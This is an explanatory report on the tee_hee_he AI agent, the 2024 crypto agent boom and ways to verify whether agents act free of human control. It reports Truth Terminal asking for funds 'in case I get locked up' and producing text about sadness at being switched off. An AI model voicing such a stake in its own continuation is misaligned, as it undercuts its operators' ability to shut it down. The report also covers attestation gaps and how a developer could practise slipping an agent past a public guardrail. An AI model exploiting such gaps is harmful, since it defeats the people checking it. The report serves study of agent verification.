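# Andrew Miller, tee_hee_he and the Crypto AI Agents of 2024

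## Andrew Miller and the crypto AI agents of late 2024

tee_hee_he is an AI agent that began posting on the social network X, formerly Twitter, on 29 October 2024. Its six creators included Andrew Miller, a computer scientist who works on cryptocurrencies and secure hardware. X already had plenty of automated accounts, and that autumn one of them had helped push a cryptocurrency token to a value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders could not tell how automated such accounts really were. The team built tee_hee_he to show that a program could hold an account and a wallet by itself, and that strangers could check.

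An *AI agent* here means a program that repeatedly prompts a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to generate its next action and then carries out that action, for example by publishing a post or making a payment. The model only produces text, and the program holds the passwords needed to act on it. Every agent has an *operator*, the person or company that runs it and could act in its name, change it or switch it off.

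Unlike a bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a legal owner. Whoever knows its *private key*, a secret number, can spend the money, so a program can hold funds about as easily as a person can. But a person who has seen the key can keep a copy, so someone may secretly be able to spend from a wallet that supposedly belongs to a program. Much of the money in the 2024 boom went into *memecoins*, tokens with no product behind them that people trade on attention and jokes. Websites such as Pump.fun let anyone create a memecoin on Solana, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that records who holds what).

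A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of a processor that runs a program so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. If the program generates a password inside the TEE and never sends it out, no person learns it. Outsiders can use *remote attestation* to check which program is running. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the program, and anyone can compute a fingerprint of the published code and compare it with the certificate. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but no longer the operator's word.

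### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The boom began with an account named Truth Terminal. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, dates the account's debut to 17 June 2024 and describes it as a performance art experiment by the AI artist Andy Ayrey. The account posted absurd and often obscene material, and Ayrey had some part in what it posted.

In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, negotiated with the account in public. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, quotes the bot asking for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust its model and a further $20,000 to $30,000 "in case I get locked up". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant. The bot's posts also suggested a future token that only people with enough engagement with the account could buy, and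 users soon began farming replies. This gave people a financial reason to talk to the bot months before any token existed, and its output depended partly on what they said.

In October 2024 an anonymous Pump.fun user created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a token named after a phrase in the bot's posts about a crude old internet meme. DL News reported that the developer had only tagged the bot in a post, and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page likewise credits a Pump.fun user with creating the token and the bot with adopting it. Traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into discussing it, until the account posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." By the time Squiffs wrote, the token's market value had risen from $4,000 to $19 million. Ayrey was not entirely pleased, writing that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," meaning that however the model continued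 a text, it ended up advertising.

GOAT reached its highest price, $1.36, on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* page. Since about a billion tokens exist, that price implies a market value of about $1.36 billion, although nobody could have sold the whole supply at that price. Hu and colleagues place the peak in December, which the price record contradicts. McGrath (2024), in *Ew*, a Fortune article on the memecoin craze, reported that GOAT's market value had fallen to $510 million by 19 December. Walen (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*, reported that it was $19.49 million on 25 September 2026. This was under 2 percent of the peak and almost exactly what the token was worth when the bot's endorsement first made news.

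The bot drew attention to the token but did not create it, although people often say that it made itself rich. Once holders' profits depended on its next post, anyone who could influence its posts or write them could move the price, and Ayrey was able to do both.

### The agents that followed

Other developers soon made it easy to build similar agents. Shaw Walters released ElizaOS, open-source code for building agents that run social media accounts and manage wallets. A token called ai16z accompanied it, its name a play on "a16z", the usual abbreviation of Andreessen Horowitz. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) describes the token as supporting both the ElizaOS code and a venture fund run by a DAO, an organisation whose members vote and hold money through programs on a blockchain. Hu and colleagues repeat the project's claim to be the first venture fund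 fully managed by an AI agent, with members offering recommendations. Buyers later disputed that claim in a proposed class action of April 2026, which accuses the founders of fraud, according to Claim Depot's *AI16Z class action alleges founders faked AI agent*.

Spore.fun tied agents to tokens more closely. A stranger had made the GOAT token before the bot picked it up, whereas each Spore.fun agent started by issuing its own token through Pump.fun. The token then traded on Solana's exchanges, and the agent's survival depended on how the token performed. Agents could also "breed", producing new agents. Spore.fun used ElizaOS and ran on TEEs rented from Phala, a company that sells secure computing to blockchain projects. Virtuals Protocol sold people who could barely code a toolkit for building agents with tokens attached.

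Hu and colleagues cite a combined market value of $10 billion for the tokens of all such agents by December 2024. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* puts the peak at about $20 billion on 6 January 2025, after which the total fell 43.5 percent within days, to $11.3 billion. Both totals measure the price of tokens, and some of those tokens had very little to do with AI agents. Blockworks counted Fartcoin among the three largest, but in McGrath's account a chatbot had only thought up the idea for it, and an unidentified person had launched it. Blockworks also remarked that the sector rested on "promised — rather than current — utility".

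The price of ai16z halved in a single week in January 2025 and kept falling. The project renamed itself ElizaOS the same month at Andreessen Horowitz's request, and by the time it sued X later that year, its token had fallen from $2.4 billion to $100 million, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X*. In August 2026 Walters declared the token "dead". He said the team had spent its remaining treasury on settling a class action and that he would never launch or support another token linked to the project, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* valued what was left of the token at about $305,000.

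Some of the sector survived. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) listed the Virtuals token at $500 million to $800 million in May 2026. CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap* showed the whole category at $2.79 billion around mid-2026. CoinGecko defines the category differently from Blockworks, so the comparison with the $20 billion peak is rough, but the different definitions could not plausibly account for a drop that large.

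### Miller's route to account delegation

Miller came to agents from cryptography, and for years he disliked the hardware he later promoted. In a Zero Knowledge podcast interview recorded before tee_hee_he existed, he said that Bitcoin had drawn him away from a graduate career in virtual reality and graphics. He turned to consensus protocols, which let computers that do not trust one another agree on a shared ledger, and then to ways of computing on private data. He was one of six people who generated the secret starting parameters of Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments. Into the Bytecode's *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research, and the early days* lists him as a board member of the Zcash Foundation and an associate director of IC3, an academic centre for blockchain research.

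Miller recalled that he initially thought "SGX sucks" (SGX is Intel's older TEE) and that trusted hardware in general was bad for users and for freedom. He chose to work instead on multiparty computation, in which several computers each hold a share of a secret and calculate with it jointly, so that no single machine sees the whole. He spent about three years on one such system. It was slow and hard to program, but he said he would have kept working on those problems. He changed his mind because the people running the machines could collude by pooling their shares to decrypt everything. Asking them whether they had done so would not settle the question, since they could not prove that they hadn't. Keeping each share inside a TEE prevents the machine's owner from extracting it and pooling it with the others.

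An operator who knows an agent's password is in much the same position as those machine owners. Even if he has never used it, he cannot show that he hasn't.

In the same interview, Miller acknowledged that Intel could build in a backdoor or sign a false attestation. He also predicted that developers would use TEEs as a shortcut where stronger cryptography would work, and said he would resist that trend if he could. In the long term, he hoped for multiparty computation inside TEEs, on chips whose workings users could verify.

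tee_hee_he follows directly from work on *account delegation*, which means giving a program some or all control of an online account under enforceable limits. Miller, Sinisa Matetic and three other researchers set out the idea in a 2018 paper, *DelegaTEE*. A user places a logged-in session inside a TEE, which lets somebody else use the account within fixed rules. The user can lend or sell limited access without revealing the password, and the website need not cooperate or know. On Zero Knowledge, Miller also described a stronger version, in which the program inside the TEE uses the "forgot password" procedure to set a new password that only it holds.

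By 2024 Miller was working with Flashbots, an organisation that studies the profits available from ordering blockchain transactions. Xinyuan Sun and Ryan MacArthur built Teleport there to demonstrate how people could delegate access to their X accounts. X lets outside apps have either read access or read and write access, and write access includes deleting posts, unfollowing people and changing the profile photo. Teleport kept this full access inside a TEE and issued a link that let whoever received it post from the account once.

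The prototype's first unusual use was in a livestreamed magic show involving Bobu, a cartoon character from the Azuki collection of digital art. Holders of Bobu tokens vote on what to do with him. Volunteers from the audience authorised the show's app to use their X accounts, which then all posted at once. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, a write-up by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues that Miller co-signed, explains how they kept the app from doing anything more. The volunteers' access tokens stayed inside the TEE. A program on the Arbitrum blockchain kept a counter that could only go up, so that nobody could use the same permission twice, and a public log recorded what happened. They describe the system as a prototype without a security audit, suited to low stakes, and concede that bad data from the service connecting it to the blockchain could have disrupted it.

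Bobu's volunteers still owned their accounts and could withdraw consent from X's settings page. Sun and colleagues describe this as partial control, and suggest that higher-stakes applications might need the TEE to take full control of an account.

### The launch and the $TEE token

tee_hee_he was that complete takeover, with an AI agent as the new holder. The launch text, which the AI company Nous Research published on its website, credits members of Teleport, Flashbots and Nous Research and lists six creators by their online names: ropirito, sxysun, socrates1024, karan4d, rpal_ and dillonrolnick. The third is Miller's handle on X. All six signed the text, and it marks no passage as his alone, so its claims and its rather exuberant tone belong to the team.

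The text uses Truth Terminal as its example of the problem. The team concedes that Truth Terminal's operator might be relaying the model's words faithfully, but he and the bot both hold the account and the wallet key, so followers cannot tell which of them is responsible for a given post. The team called this the *mechanical turk problem*, after the eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Their solution was *exclusive control*, meaning that only the agent's program holds the passwords and keys to its accounts. Inside a TEE, the program took over an email account and an X account, generated the key to an Ethereum wallet, and then posted every thirty minutes.

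Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a page by the company whose software ran the agent, gives the order of events in Pacific time. The agent went live at 3:16 in the afternoon of 29 October, and two of the creators announced it at 4:11. At 4:45, thirty-four minutes later, a stranger created a memecoin on Ethereum and called it $TEE. The team published its code at 7:19, and at 8:48 Walters, of ai16z, reposted the idea. (Hu and colleagues later called tee_hee_he the first full ElizaOS agent inside a TEE, but the launch text never mentions ElizaOS.)

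Phala's timeline then has $TEE reaching $45 million at noon on 29 October, more than three hours before the agent existed. This must be a misprint, probably for midnight. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) dates the token's start to around 8 a.m. on 30 October, which matches Phala's 4:45 p.m. if ChainCatcher is using China time. It says the token approached $50 million within six hours. The token soon fell to $20 million, leaving late buyers with losses.

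The launch text said in capitals that the experiment and the agent had no affiliation with any token. Miller seems to have made no separate comment on $TEE under his own name. Some traders were suspicious anyway. The agent's first post was its wallet address, which invited people to send money. According to an X user cited by ChainCatcher, the first wallet to do so had also bought $TEE very early and kept most of it. This is consistent with an insider, but equally with a speculator who was watching closely on a day when new AI tokens could multiply in value within hours.

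The attestation certificate identifies the program inside the TEE, so anyone who reads the code can see whether the agent was set up to create a token. Phala argued that this settles the matter, but the hardware cannot certify what the creators or their friends did with their own wallets, and the public had only the team's word on that point.

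## How much humans did behind agents called autonomous

In 2024, a developer who called an agent autonomous might have meant that a program, not a person, chose what it posted and bought, that no person held its passwords and keys, or that nobody could change it or switch it off. An agent can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a company's customer-service chatbot writes its own replies, but the company owns its accounts and can replace it.

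Blockchain developers and AI researchers also use "autonomous" differently, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use the word for a program that nobody can tamper with or shut down. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It lets an agent make payments without waiting for a person's approval, but that is automation, which conventional payment systems can offer too. Whoever runs the servers can still shut the agent down.

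### Ayrey's part in Truth Terminal

Ayrey openly acknowledged shaping Truth Terminal's output. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, he described his method: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions." A branch is one of many ways a language model might continue a text. Ayrey picked a continuation that interested him, had the model continue from there, and picked again. Someone who picks among four continuations five times in a row has chosen what the public sees from 1,024 possible texts, even if the model wrote every word.

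According to *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, an IBM article about Andreessen's grant, Ayrey also approved the bot's posts and decided whom it interacted with on X. Neither IBM nor CIP reported how many drafts he rejected or whether any posts went out without his approval, so how much he contributed to any given post is unknown.

His influence began earlier, with the training. He further trained Llama 70b, an open model, through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. He told CIP that about 500 megabytes of text had been enough for the model to absorb his outlook. He thought the bot had influenced him too, since its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. He wasn't sure whether the agent was the model, the ideas that people turned into tokens, or the bot whose branches he was selecting.

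Ayrey helped choose the bot's posts and shared the account and the wallet with it. He could evidently also turn it off when he liked. He recalled that early on, the model produced text about feeling sad when he turned it off after playing with it.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe Truth Terminal as a chatbot that "independently manages" its X account and wallet. They say supporters trusted it because of "the absence of human operators", which supposedly ruled out manipulation. Supporters may have believed this, but Ayrey's account contradicts it. His account is also the better evidence, because he was there and had little reason to exaggerate his own role in a bot that people admired for its independence.

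### The puppet argument

The tee_hee_he team objected that followers had to take an operator's word for how much he did. From this they drew a much stronger conclusion. In the launch text on Nous Research's website, they wrote of any AI without an attestation that "it's not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet." Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is autonomous only if no human can act in its name.
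2. Observers cannot verify a developer's promise not to interfere.
3. Only attested exclusive control can settle the matter.
4. Therefore, an agent without an attestation is a puppet.

The requirement that no human *can* act in the agent's name is stricter than it may sound, because it rules out access even if nobody uses it. A manager who can open an employee's email account may never do so, in which case the employee has written every message. The team compared an agent to a puppet whose strings remain in place even though the puppeteer promises not to pull them. But knowing who has the passwords doesn't reveal who chose the words. People can also influence the words without a password, as traders did when they coaxed Truth Terminal into discussing GOAT.

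The requirement makes more sense where money is involved. An operator may behave perfectly for months, then write one post himself and sell his tokens into the resulting rally, so a buyer has reason to care about what the operator could still do. By the same standard, tee_hee_he's autonomy was limited to seven days, because the team had programmed it to release the credentials to them after that.

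The team was most clearly right about promises, since a developer who knows the password cannot show that he has never used it. His denial is therefore almost useless as evidence, though an admission still counts for something. People could reasonably believe Ayrey when he said that he selected the branches, but they would have had no way to check a claim that he never touched them.

The team also described an alternative to attested exclusive control, in which an agent would sign each post with a private key that only it holds. Followers could then ignore any unsigned post, no matter who else had the account password. This would still require keeping the key from the developer, for example with a TEE. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes verifiable execution traces, which are records of an agent's run that outsiders can check, and includes a prototype for inspecting the trace behind a trading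 agent's decisions. Allen and colleagues note that cryptography can also prove that a particular model produced a particular output, although this takes a great deal of computation. These methods would show where a post or trade came from, but not that nobody else could log in, so whether they are enough depends on which kind of autonomy is in dispute.

A program can also pass the team's test while deciding nothing of interest. Suppose a simple script inside a TEE posts a random quotation every half hour to an account that nobody else can open. It would pass, because it has exclusive control of the account and a certificate to prove it. An agent on an ordinary rented server would fail, even if its developer never interfered. The team could reply that anyone who read the script's published code would see what it was. This is a good reply, but exclusive control guarantees only that no person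 is posting alongside the program. People would have to read the code to learn whether the program makes any decisions, or takes orders from a person through some other channel.

The argument's last step fails because an agent can be free of human interference even if no attestation proves it. Still, followers have no good reason to rely on an agent's independence when their only evidence for it is the operator's word, especially if the operator owns some of the token.

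The team seems to have been undecided about how strongly to make this point. Its launch text, listed as *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* in Flashbots' weekly reading list, *The MEV Letter*, has versions from Medium and Nous Research's website that differ in tone. In the Medium version, which survives in a mirrored copy, the team wrote that Truth Terminal is not "alive" because it cannot run away, and warned that developers of more commercial agents may cheat their followers. The Nous Research version contains neither remark. It instead likens Truth Terminal to a child on training wheels, whose parent may love freedom but cannot prove it. It is unclear which version came first or why they differ. The remark about running away is odd because tee_hee_he couldn't run away either. It ran on a single machine, which the team could unplug. The warning about cheating is a better argument for attestation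 than the talk of puppets, because it explains why followers should care.

No statement by Miller himself about hype or faked autonomy has surfaced. He discussed TEE-based internet agents on Into the Bytecode in December 2024, and Hu and colleagues studied a recording of a 2025 panel that included him but do not quote him. The closest is a warning in a survey by Allen and colleagues that a wallet does not make an agent independent. Miller is one of the survey's 25 authors, so the warning is at most partly his. His teammate Ropirito was blunter, at least as summarised in the notes to *Agents with Agency*, his interview on the AI Rebels podcast. According to those notes, he explained why most projects are mere tool-wrappers "masquerading as autonomy", meaning programs that connect a language model to some software and are presented as agents.

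### People posing as agents

The closest thing to a documented fake in the 2024 boom is an allegation by ai16z buyers that a supposedly AI-run fund was not run by AI at all. The more detailed cases come from outside the boom.

Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases without human help, apart from a few "edge cases". According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), a press release by the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the true automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly completed the orders by hand while Saniger raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors also allege that he told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. They charged him with securities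 fraud and wire fraud, but the accusations were unproven when they announced the charges.

If the accusations are right, Nate was fully a mechanical turk, but nobody would have needed a TEE to find that out, because anyone with access to the company's own dashboard could have read the figure. People who follow an account on X have no such access, and the tee_hee_he team had their situation in mind.

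Other people pose as AI for laughs. According to NPR's *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots*, the comedian Ben Palmer set up websites with addresses much like those of real AI services and answered the visitors himself. One visitor kept asking for an article on climate change even after Palmer explained that the site was a joke, so Palmer had ChatGPT write one and passed it on. On the screen, it would have looked the same as if a chatbot had answered directly.

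The greatest public confusion over whether humans or agents were speaking came with Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that agents there appeared to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity, and that a memecoin rose 1,800 percent on the excitement. The security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Those people could stop the agents, but the count is little evidence of who wrote the posts, because one person can set up 88 agents and leave them to run on their own. Roytburg (2026), in Fortune, nevertheless took it to mean that the vast majority of the agents were not autonomous at all.

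A security hole let people post as any agent on the site. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Euronews (2026) reported that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had posed as Agent #847,291 and posted a popular manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Like Ayrey's statement, this is an admission, but claiming a famous prank also brings some attention.

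*On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review writer who called even the bot-written posts "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had created the accounts and supplied the prompts. This is a much broader idea of a puppet than the tee_hee_he team's. If an agent is a puppet whenever people set it up and tell it how to behave, then no attestation can establish its autonomy, and tee_hee_he was also a puppet.

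Li tried to measure how often people intervened, using only the times of posts. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person prompting it at odd moments should make them less even. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3 percent scored as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced. Li also looked at the origins of six viral phenomena, and none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

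An outage at Moltbook allowed a partial check of Li's interpretation. The site was offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular rhythms, a far higher share than usual. This suggests that the irregular agents had attentive owners, as that interpretation requires.

But timing cannot show who wrote a post, because an owner could dictate every word and still publish on schedule. Li also found that irregular agents were no more likely than regular ones to post promotional material or show other signs of a person's instructions. Four accounts, coordinated to within a second, produced 32 percent of all comments on the site. A person could not have typed the comments that fast, but someone presumably built the operation and chose its purpose.

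An irregularly timed post may equally be the model's own work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), whose researchers ran OpenClaw agents themselves, found that the agents rarely used scheduled wake-ups to pursue a goal and instead asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Technical problems may have been partly to blame. Most actions that looked autonomous came after a person had noticed a failure, restarted a job or sent the agent a message such as "check email". If an owner often told an agent to look at Moltbook, its posts might come at uneven intervals. Li's measure could then count the agent as human-influenced, even if the model decided each time whether to post and what to write.

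## What tee_hee_he proved and what it left to trust

Li had to guess at human involvement from the timing of posts because there was no better evidence for Moltbook's agents. tee_hee_he had a certificate, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the program got its accounts, since people had owned one of them first.

### Taking over the accounts

The wallet was the easy part because the program generated its private key inside the TEE and never sent it to an outside service. The wallet also had no previous owner and no company that could reset it.

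An X account offers its former owner several ways back in. He can reset the password through the linked email address or phone number, carry on in a browser that is still logged in, or post through an app he authorised months ago. The program had to close all of these routes. Nous Research's launch text gives the order:

1. The program opened a browser inside the TEE and prompted the team for the address and password of an account at Cock.li, an email provider. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself.
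2. It logged in to X and replaced that password too. It changed the linked email address to the one it now controlled, and deleted any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It used the browser to authorise its own access to the account and obtained an OAuth token, a credential that let it read, post and send direct messages without logging in each time.
4. From then on, it posted with the token.

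The email account had to come first, because the team could have reset any new X password while it could still read the linked inbox. An email server inside the TEE would also have worked, but the team chose Cock.li because its accounts can exist without a recovery address and its password page was easy to script. The token was also a practical choice, since X was less likely to flag it as suspicious than a script-controlled browser.

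These steps shut out the team, but not X or Cock.li. Either company could presumably have reset a password on its own servers, and X could have suspended the account. The team recognised that X was an awkward platform for such an agent. They suggested in the launch text that platforms could make the procedure unnecessary by running part of their login systems in attested hardware.

### Checking the certificate

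Immediately after changing the X password, the program requested a certificate from the hardware. The certificate contains a hash of the virtual machine, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the machine's software changes. It also contains the state of the firmware, a signature traceable to Intel, and a field that the program can fill in. The program wrote the name of the X account in that field.

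The signature and the hash together identify the program that was running in the TEE. The published code shows that this program writes an account's name only after taking the account over. An outsider who saw the name in the certificate could therefore conclude that the takeover had happened.

Phala published a worked example of how to identify the program. The hardware keeps measurements in four registers. The first three are for the start of the Linux operating system, and the fourth is a running log of what the machine loads afterwards. The log's register begins as 48 zero bytes, r₀, and each new entry xᵢ updates it:

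rᵢ = SHA-384(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two strings of data. Each value depends on the previous one, so nobody can remove, alter or reorder an entry without changing the final result. tee_hee_he's log had three entries: a hash of the file system, a hash of the configuration file that names the application to run, and a hash of a security certificate. Phala put them through the formula and got the value that the hardware had signed.

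The configuration file identifies the agent's software by hash, so anyone can download and inspect that software. But the team couldn't publish the file, because it also held the agent's API keys, the passwords for outside services. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof showed that the hidden file contained the line identifying tee_hee_he's software, and that the whole file had the hash recorded in the log.

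This was clever, but it proved less than it might seem to. The code Phala published for the proof checks only that one line and the overall hash, so it would also have accepted a file in which another hidden line started a second program or changed how the first one started. Nothing suggests that the team did this, but outsiders had to trust that it hadn't.

Phala acknowledged that nobody could yet fully reproduce the base image, the operating system underneath the agent. Outsiders could run the published image and get matching measurements, but they could not compile the source code and be sure of getting the same image. To rule out a backdoor, they would have had to inspect the finished image, which is much harder than reading source code. Phala hoped that developers would make application images reproducible in future, so the agent's own software probably had the same problem. The launch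 text, however, had said that anybody could download the code from GitHub and reproduce the measurement. It also still has "TODO" in three places where links to the certificate and the images should be.

In Phala's decoded certificate, two of the three registers that are supposed to cover the start of Linux are all zeros. By Phala's method, this means the hardware had logged nothing in them, and Phala doesn't explain why. The hardware may have recorded the missing measurements elsewhere, but nobody could have detected a modified kernel from those two registers.

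Even so, an expert could check far more about tee_hee_he than about Truth Terminal.

### The seven-day limit

The team had three requirements for a fully autonomous agent: exclusive control, verifiable independence, and irrevocable delegation (a handover its creators cannot undo). For a week, tee_hee_he came close to having exclusive control, and its independence was verifiable apart from the gaps in the check. The delegation was not irrevocable, and the team never intended it to be.

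The program was due to print the account credentials in its debug log on 5 November 2024, seven days after launch. An administrator could read them there, so the handover was revocable. The launch text describes the release under the heading "Safety and Upgradeability" as a way to recover the account and to move it to a new AI owner.

Without the release, the team's main way to control the agent would have been to unplug its machine. That would have stopped the posts, but it could also have locked everyone out of the account permanently, because no person knew the password. Once the team had the credentials, they could delete a harmful post or repair the agent and restart it. The release would not have helped on the second day, when they could do little except unplug the machine. It is also unclear whether the release covered the wallet, since the launch text mentions only account credentials.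 If the private key was not included, any money in the wallet depended on the machine's survival.

This was probably a sensible compromise for a public experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with the launch text's closing claim that the credentials are locked away "where even their creators cannot tread". It also weakens the certificate, which would have passed the same checks on the eighth day, when an administrator could log in. Only people who had read about the release and counted the days would have known that exclusive control had ended.

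The language model was a bigger gap, and it was there from the start. According to the launch text, an agent consists of its memory, the loop that runs it, its accounts and its language model, and each must be credibly independent of human interference. tee_hee_he kept the first three inside the TEE, but for the language model it sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models run by various companies. The team openly said that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the prompts faithfully. The words of the posts therefore came from outside the protected hardware, and a dishonest employee at OpenRouter could have written a post by hand without making any check on the certificate fail. People also wrote the agent's code and prompts, as they do for any agent.

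Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces the project's list of limitations, which includes the reliance on OpenRouter and on a single machine. The directory also lists an X developer account among the requirements for running the agent. During tee_hee_he's first week, whoever held that account could presumably have silenced the agent by cancelling its access to X's posting interface, and whoever paid OpenRouter could have done so by stopping payment.

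Neither the team nor Phala seems to have published what happened to the account after 5 November. The only later trace is *TEE.CEO*, a forum post about Sxysama, an AI catgirl chief executive that developers built at the ETHGlobal hackathon in Bangkok in mid-November 2024. One of tee_hee_he's creators, sxysun, contributed to the project, and the post credits Miller with guidance. According to the post, one of Sxysama's two personalities "runs in Intel TDX alongside tee_hee_he" (TDX is Intel's newer TEE). This suggests that the agent was still running after the release date, but it doesn't show who was using the password by then.

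Running the model in a TEE might close the OpenRouter gap. According to the post, Sxysama's other personality did this with a 70-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia graphics processor that had its own TEE. The personality that ran beside tee_hee_he used a much larger version of Llama, with 405 billion parameters.

### Agents that call outside models

Developers who use a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI cannot run it in their own TEE. *VET Your Agent* covers agents built on such models. It assumes that the host, whoever controls the machine running the agent's code, is entirely malicious, and examines how outsiders could still verify that an output came from the agent. Every agent gets an identity document listing its model, its tools and a method for verifying each. A hash of the document serves as the agent's ID, so an operator who swaps the model also changes the ID.

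*VET Your Agent* recommends Web Proofs for calls to the model. The host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model's server, and neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the text but signs a fingerprint of it. The host can later reveal selected parts and prove that they belong to a genuine exchange with that server, while keeping its API key hidden. A simpler and faster option is a proxy, a program in a TEE that relays the messages and attests that they are genuine, but everything passes through the TEE in readable form, including the API key.

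A direct call to GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds on average in the tests, and the proxy added about a tenth of a second. With a notary, the first message took 3.3 seconds and the 32nd took 7.3, because each request sends the whole conversation again. *VET Your Agent* describes the overhead as typically under threefold. That holds for short exchanges, but by the 32nd message four of the five models had exceeded threefold, and the smallest was almost eight times slower than a direct call. Summarising older messages would make the delay grow more slowly.

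The researchers' prototype, VeriTrade, fetched prices and betting-market odds through the proxy and used Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the model calls also went through the proxy. The difference hardly matters to an agent that trades occasionally. *VET Your Agent* cites about 15 seconds per token for cryptographically proving the model's own computation, even for a network with only 61,000 parameters.

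Even with Web Proofs, tee_hee_he would still have had to trust OpenRouter, because *VET Your Agent* assumes that outside services behave as advertised. Web Proofs can prove that OpenRouter returned a given text, but not which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit in trusted hardware, which can guarantee that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Web Proofs would mainly help agents on ordinary servers, whose operators could at least show that they had not made up the model's replies.

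An operator could still choose among those replies. *VET Your Agent* acknowledges that a host can hold back outputs, delay them or present old ones, so it leaves full independence from the host as a goal for later work. Someone in Ayrey's position could run an agent ten times and publish only the reply he liked best, with a genuine proof attached. tee_hee_he did better on this point because its program posted directly to an account that nobody else could open, which gave its creators no chance to pick among drafts.

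### What a valid proof leaves out

A certificate that identifies a program is of little use to people who cannot find out what the program does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for developers who want to keep their agent private but still convince users that it runs a guardrail. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. In this design, a public guardrail runs inside a TEE and the secret agent is loaded behind it. For each reply, the hardware signs a certificate covering the guardrail's code, the user's request and the reply.

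They tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's TEE by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, corrupting the certificate in 100 and altering the reply in another 100. Verification caught the tampering every time. The TEE made the system 34 percent slower on average. It also required a server that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because everything had to fit in memory.

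The guardrails were much less dependable. Llama Guard 3, which screens for unsafe content, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. A user with a valid certificate would therefore know that the filter had run, but not that the content was safe. A malicious developer could also study a public guardrail and practise until his agent got past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

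Allen and colleagues write that trusted computers aim to guarantee that a program does what it is told, provided that somebody built it correctly. They add that a TEE can hide the program itself, in which case outsiders can use the hash only to confirm that the program has not changed. The tee_hee_he team mostly avoided this problem by publishing their code, though the hidden lines of the configuration file left a small part of the problem unsolved.

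### Physical access to the machine

Research from 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat current TEEs. That is a problem for an agent like tee_hee_he, whose TEE was supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. Phala overstated the protection in 2024 when it wrote that even "hackers with physical access to the hardware cannot tamper with the agent". No report has surfaced of such an attack on tee_hee_he.

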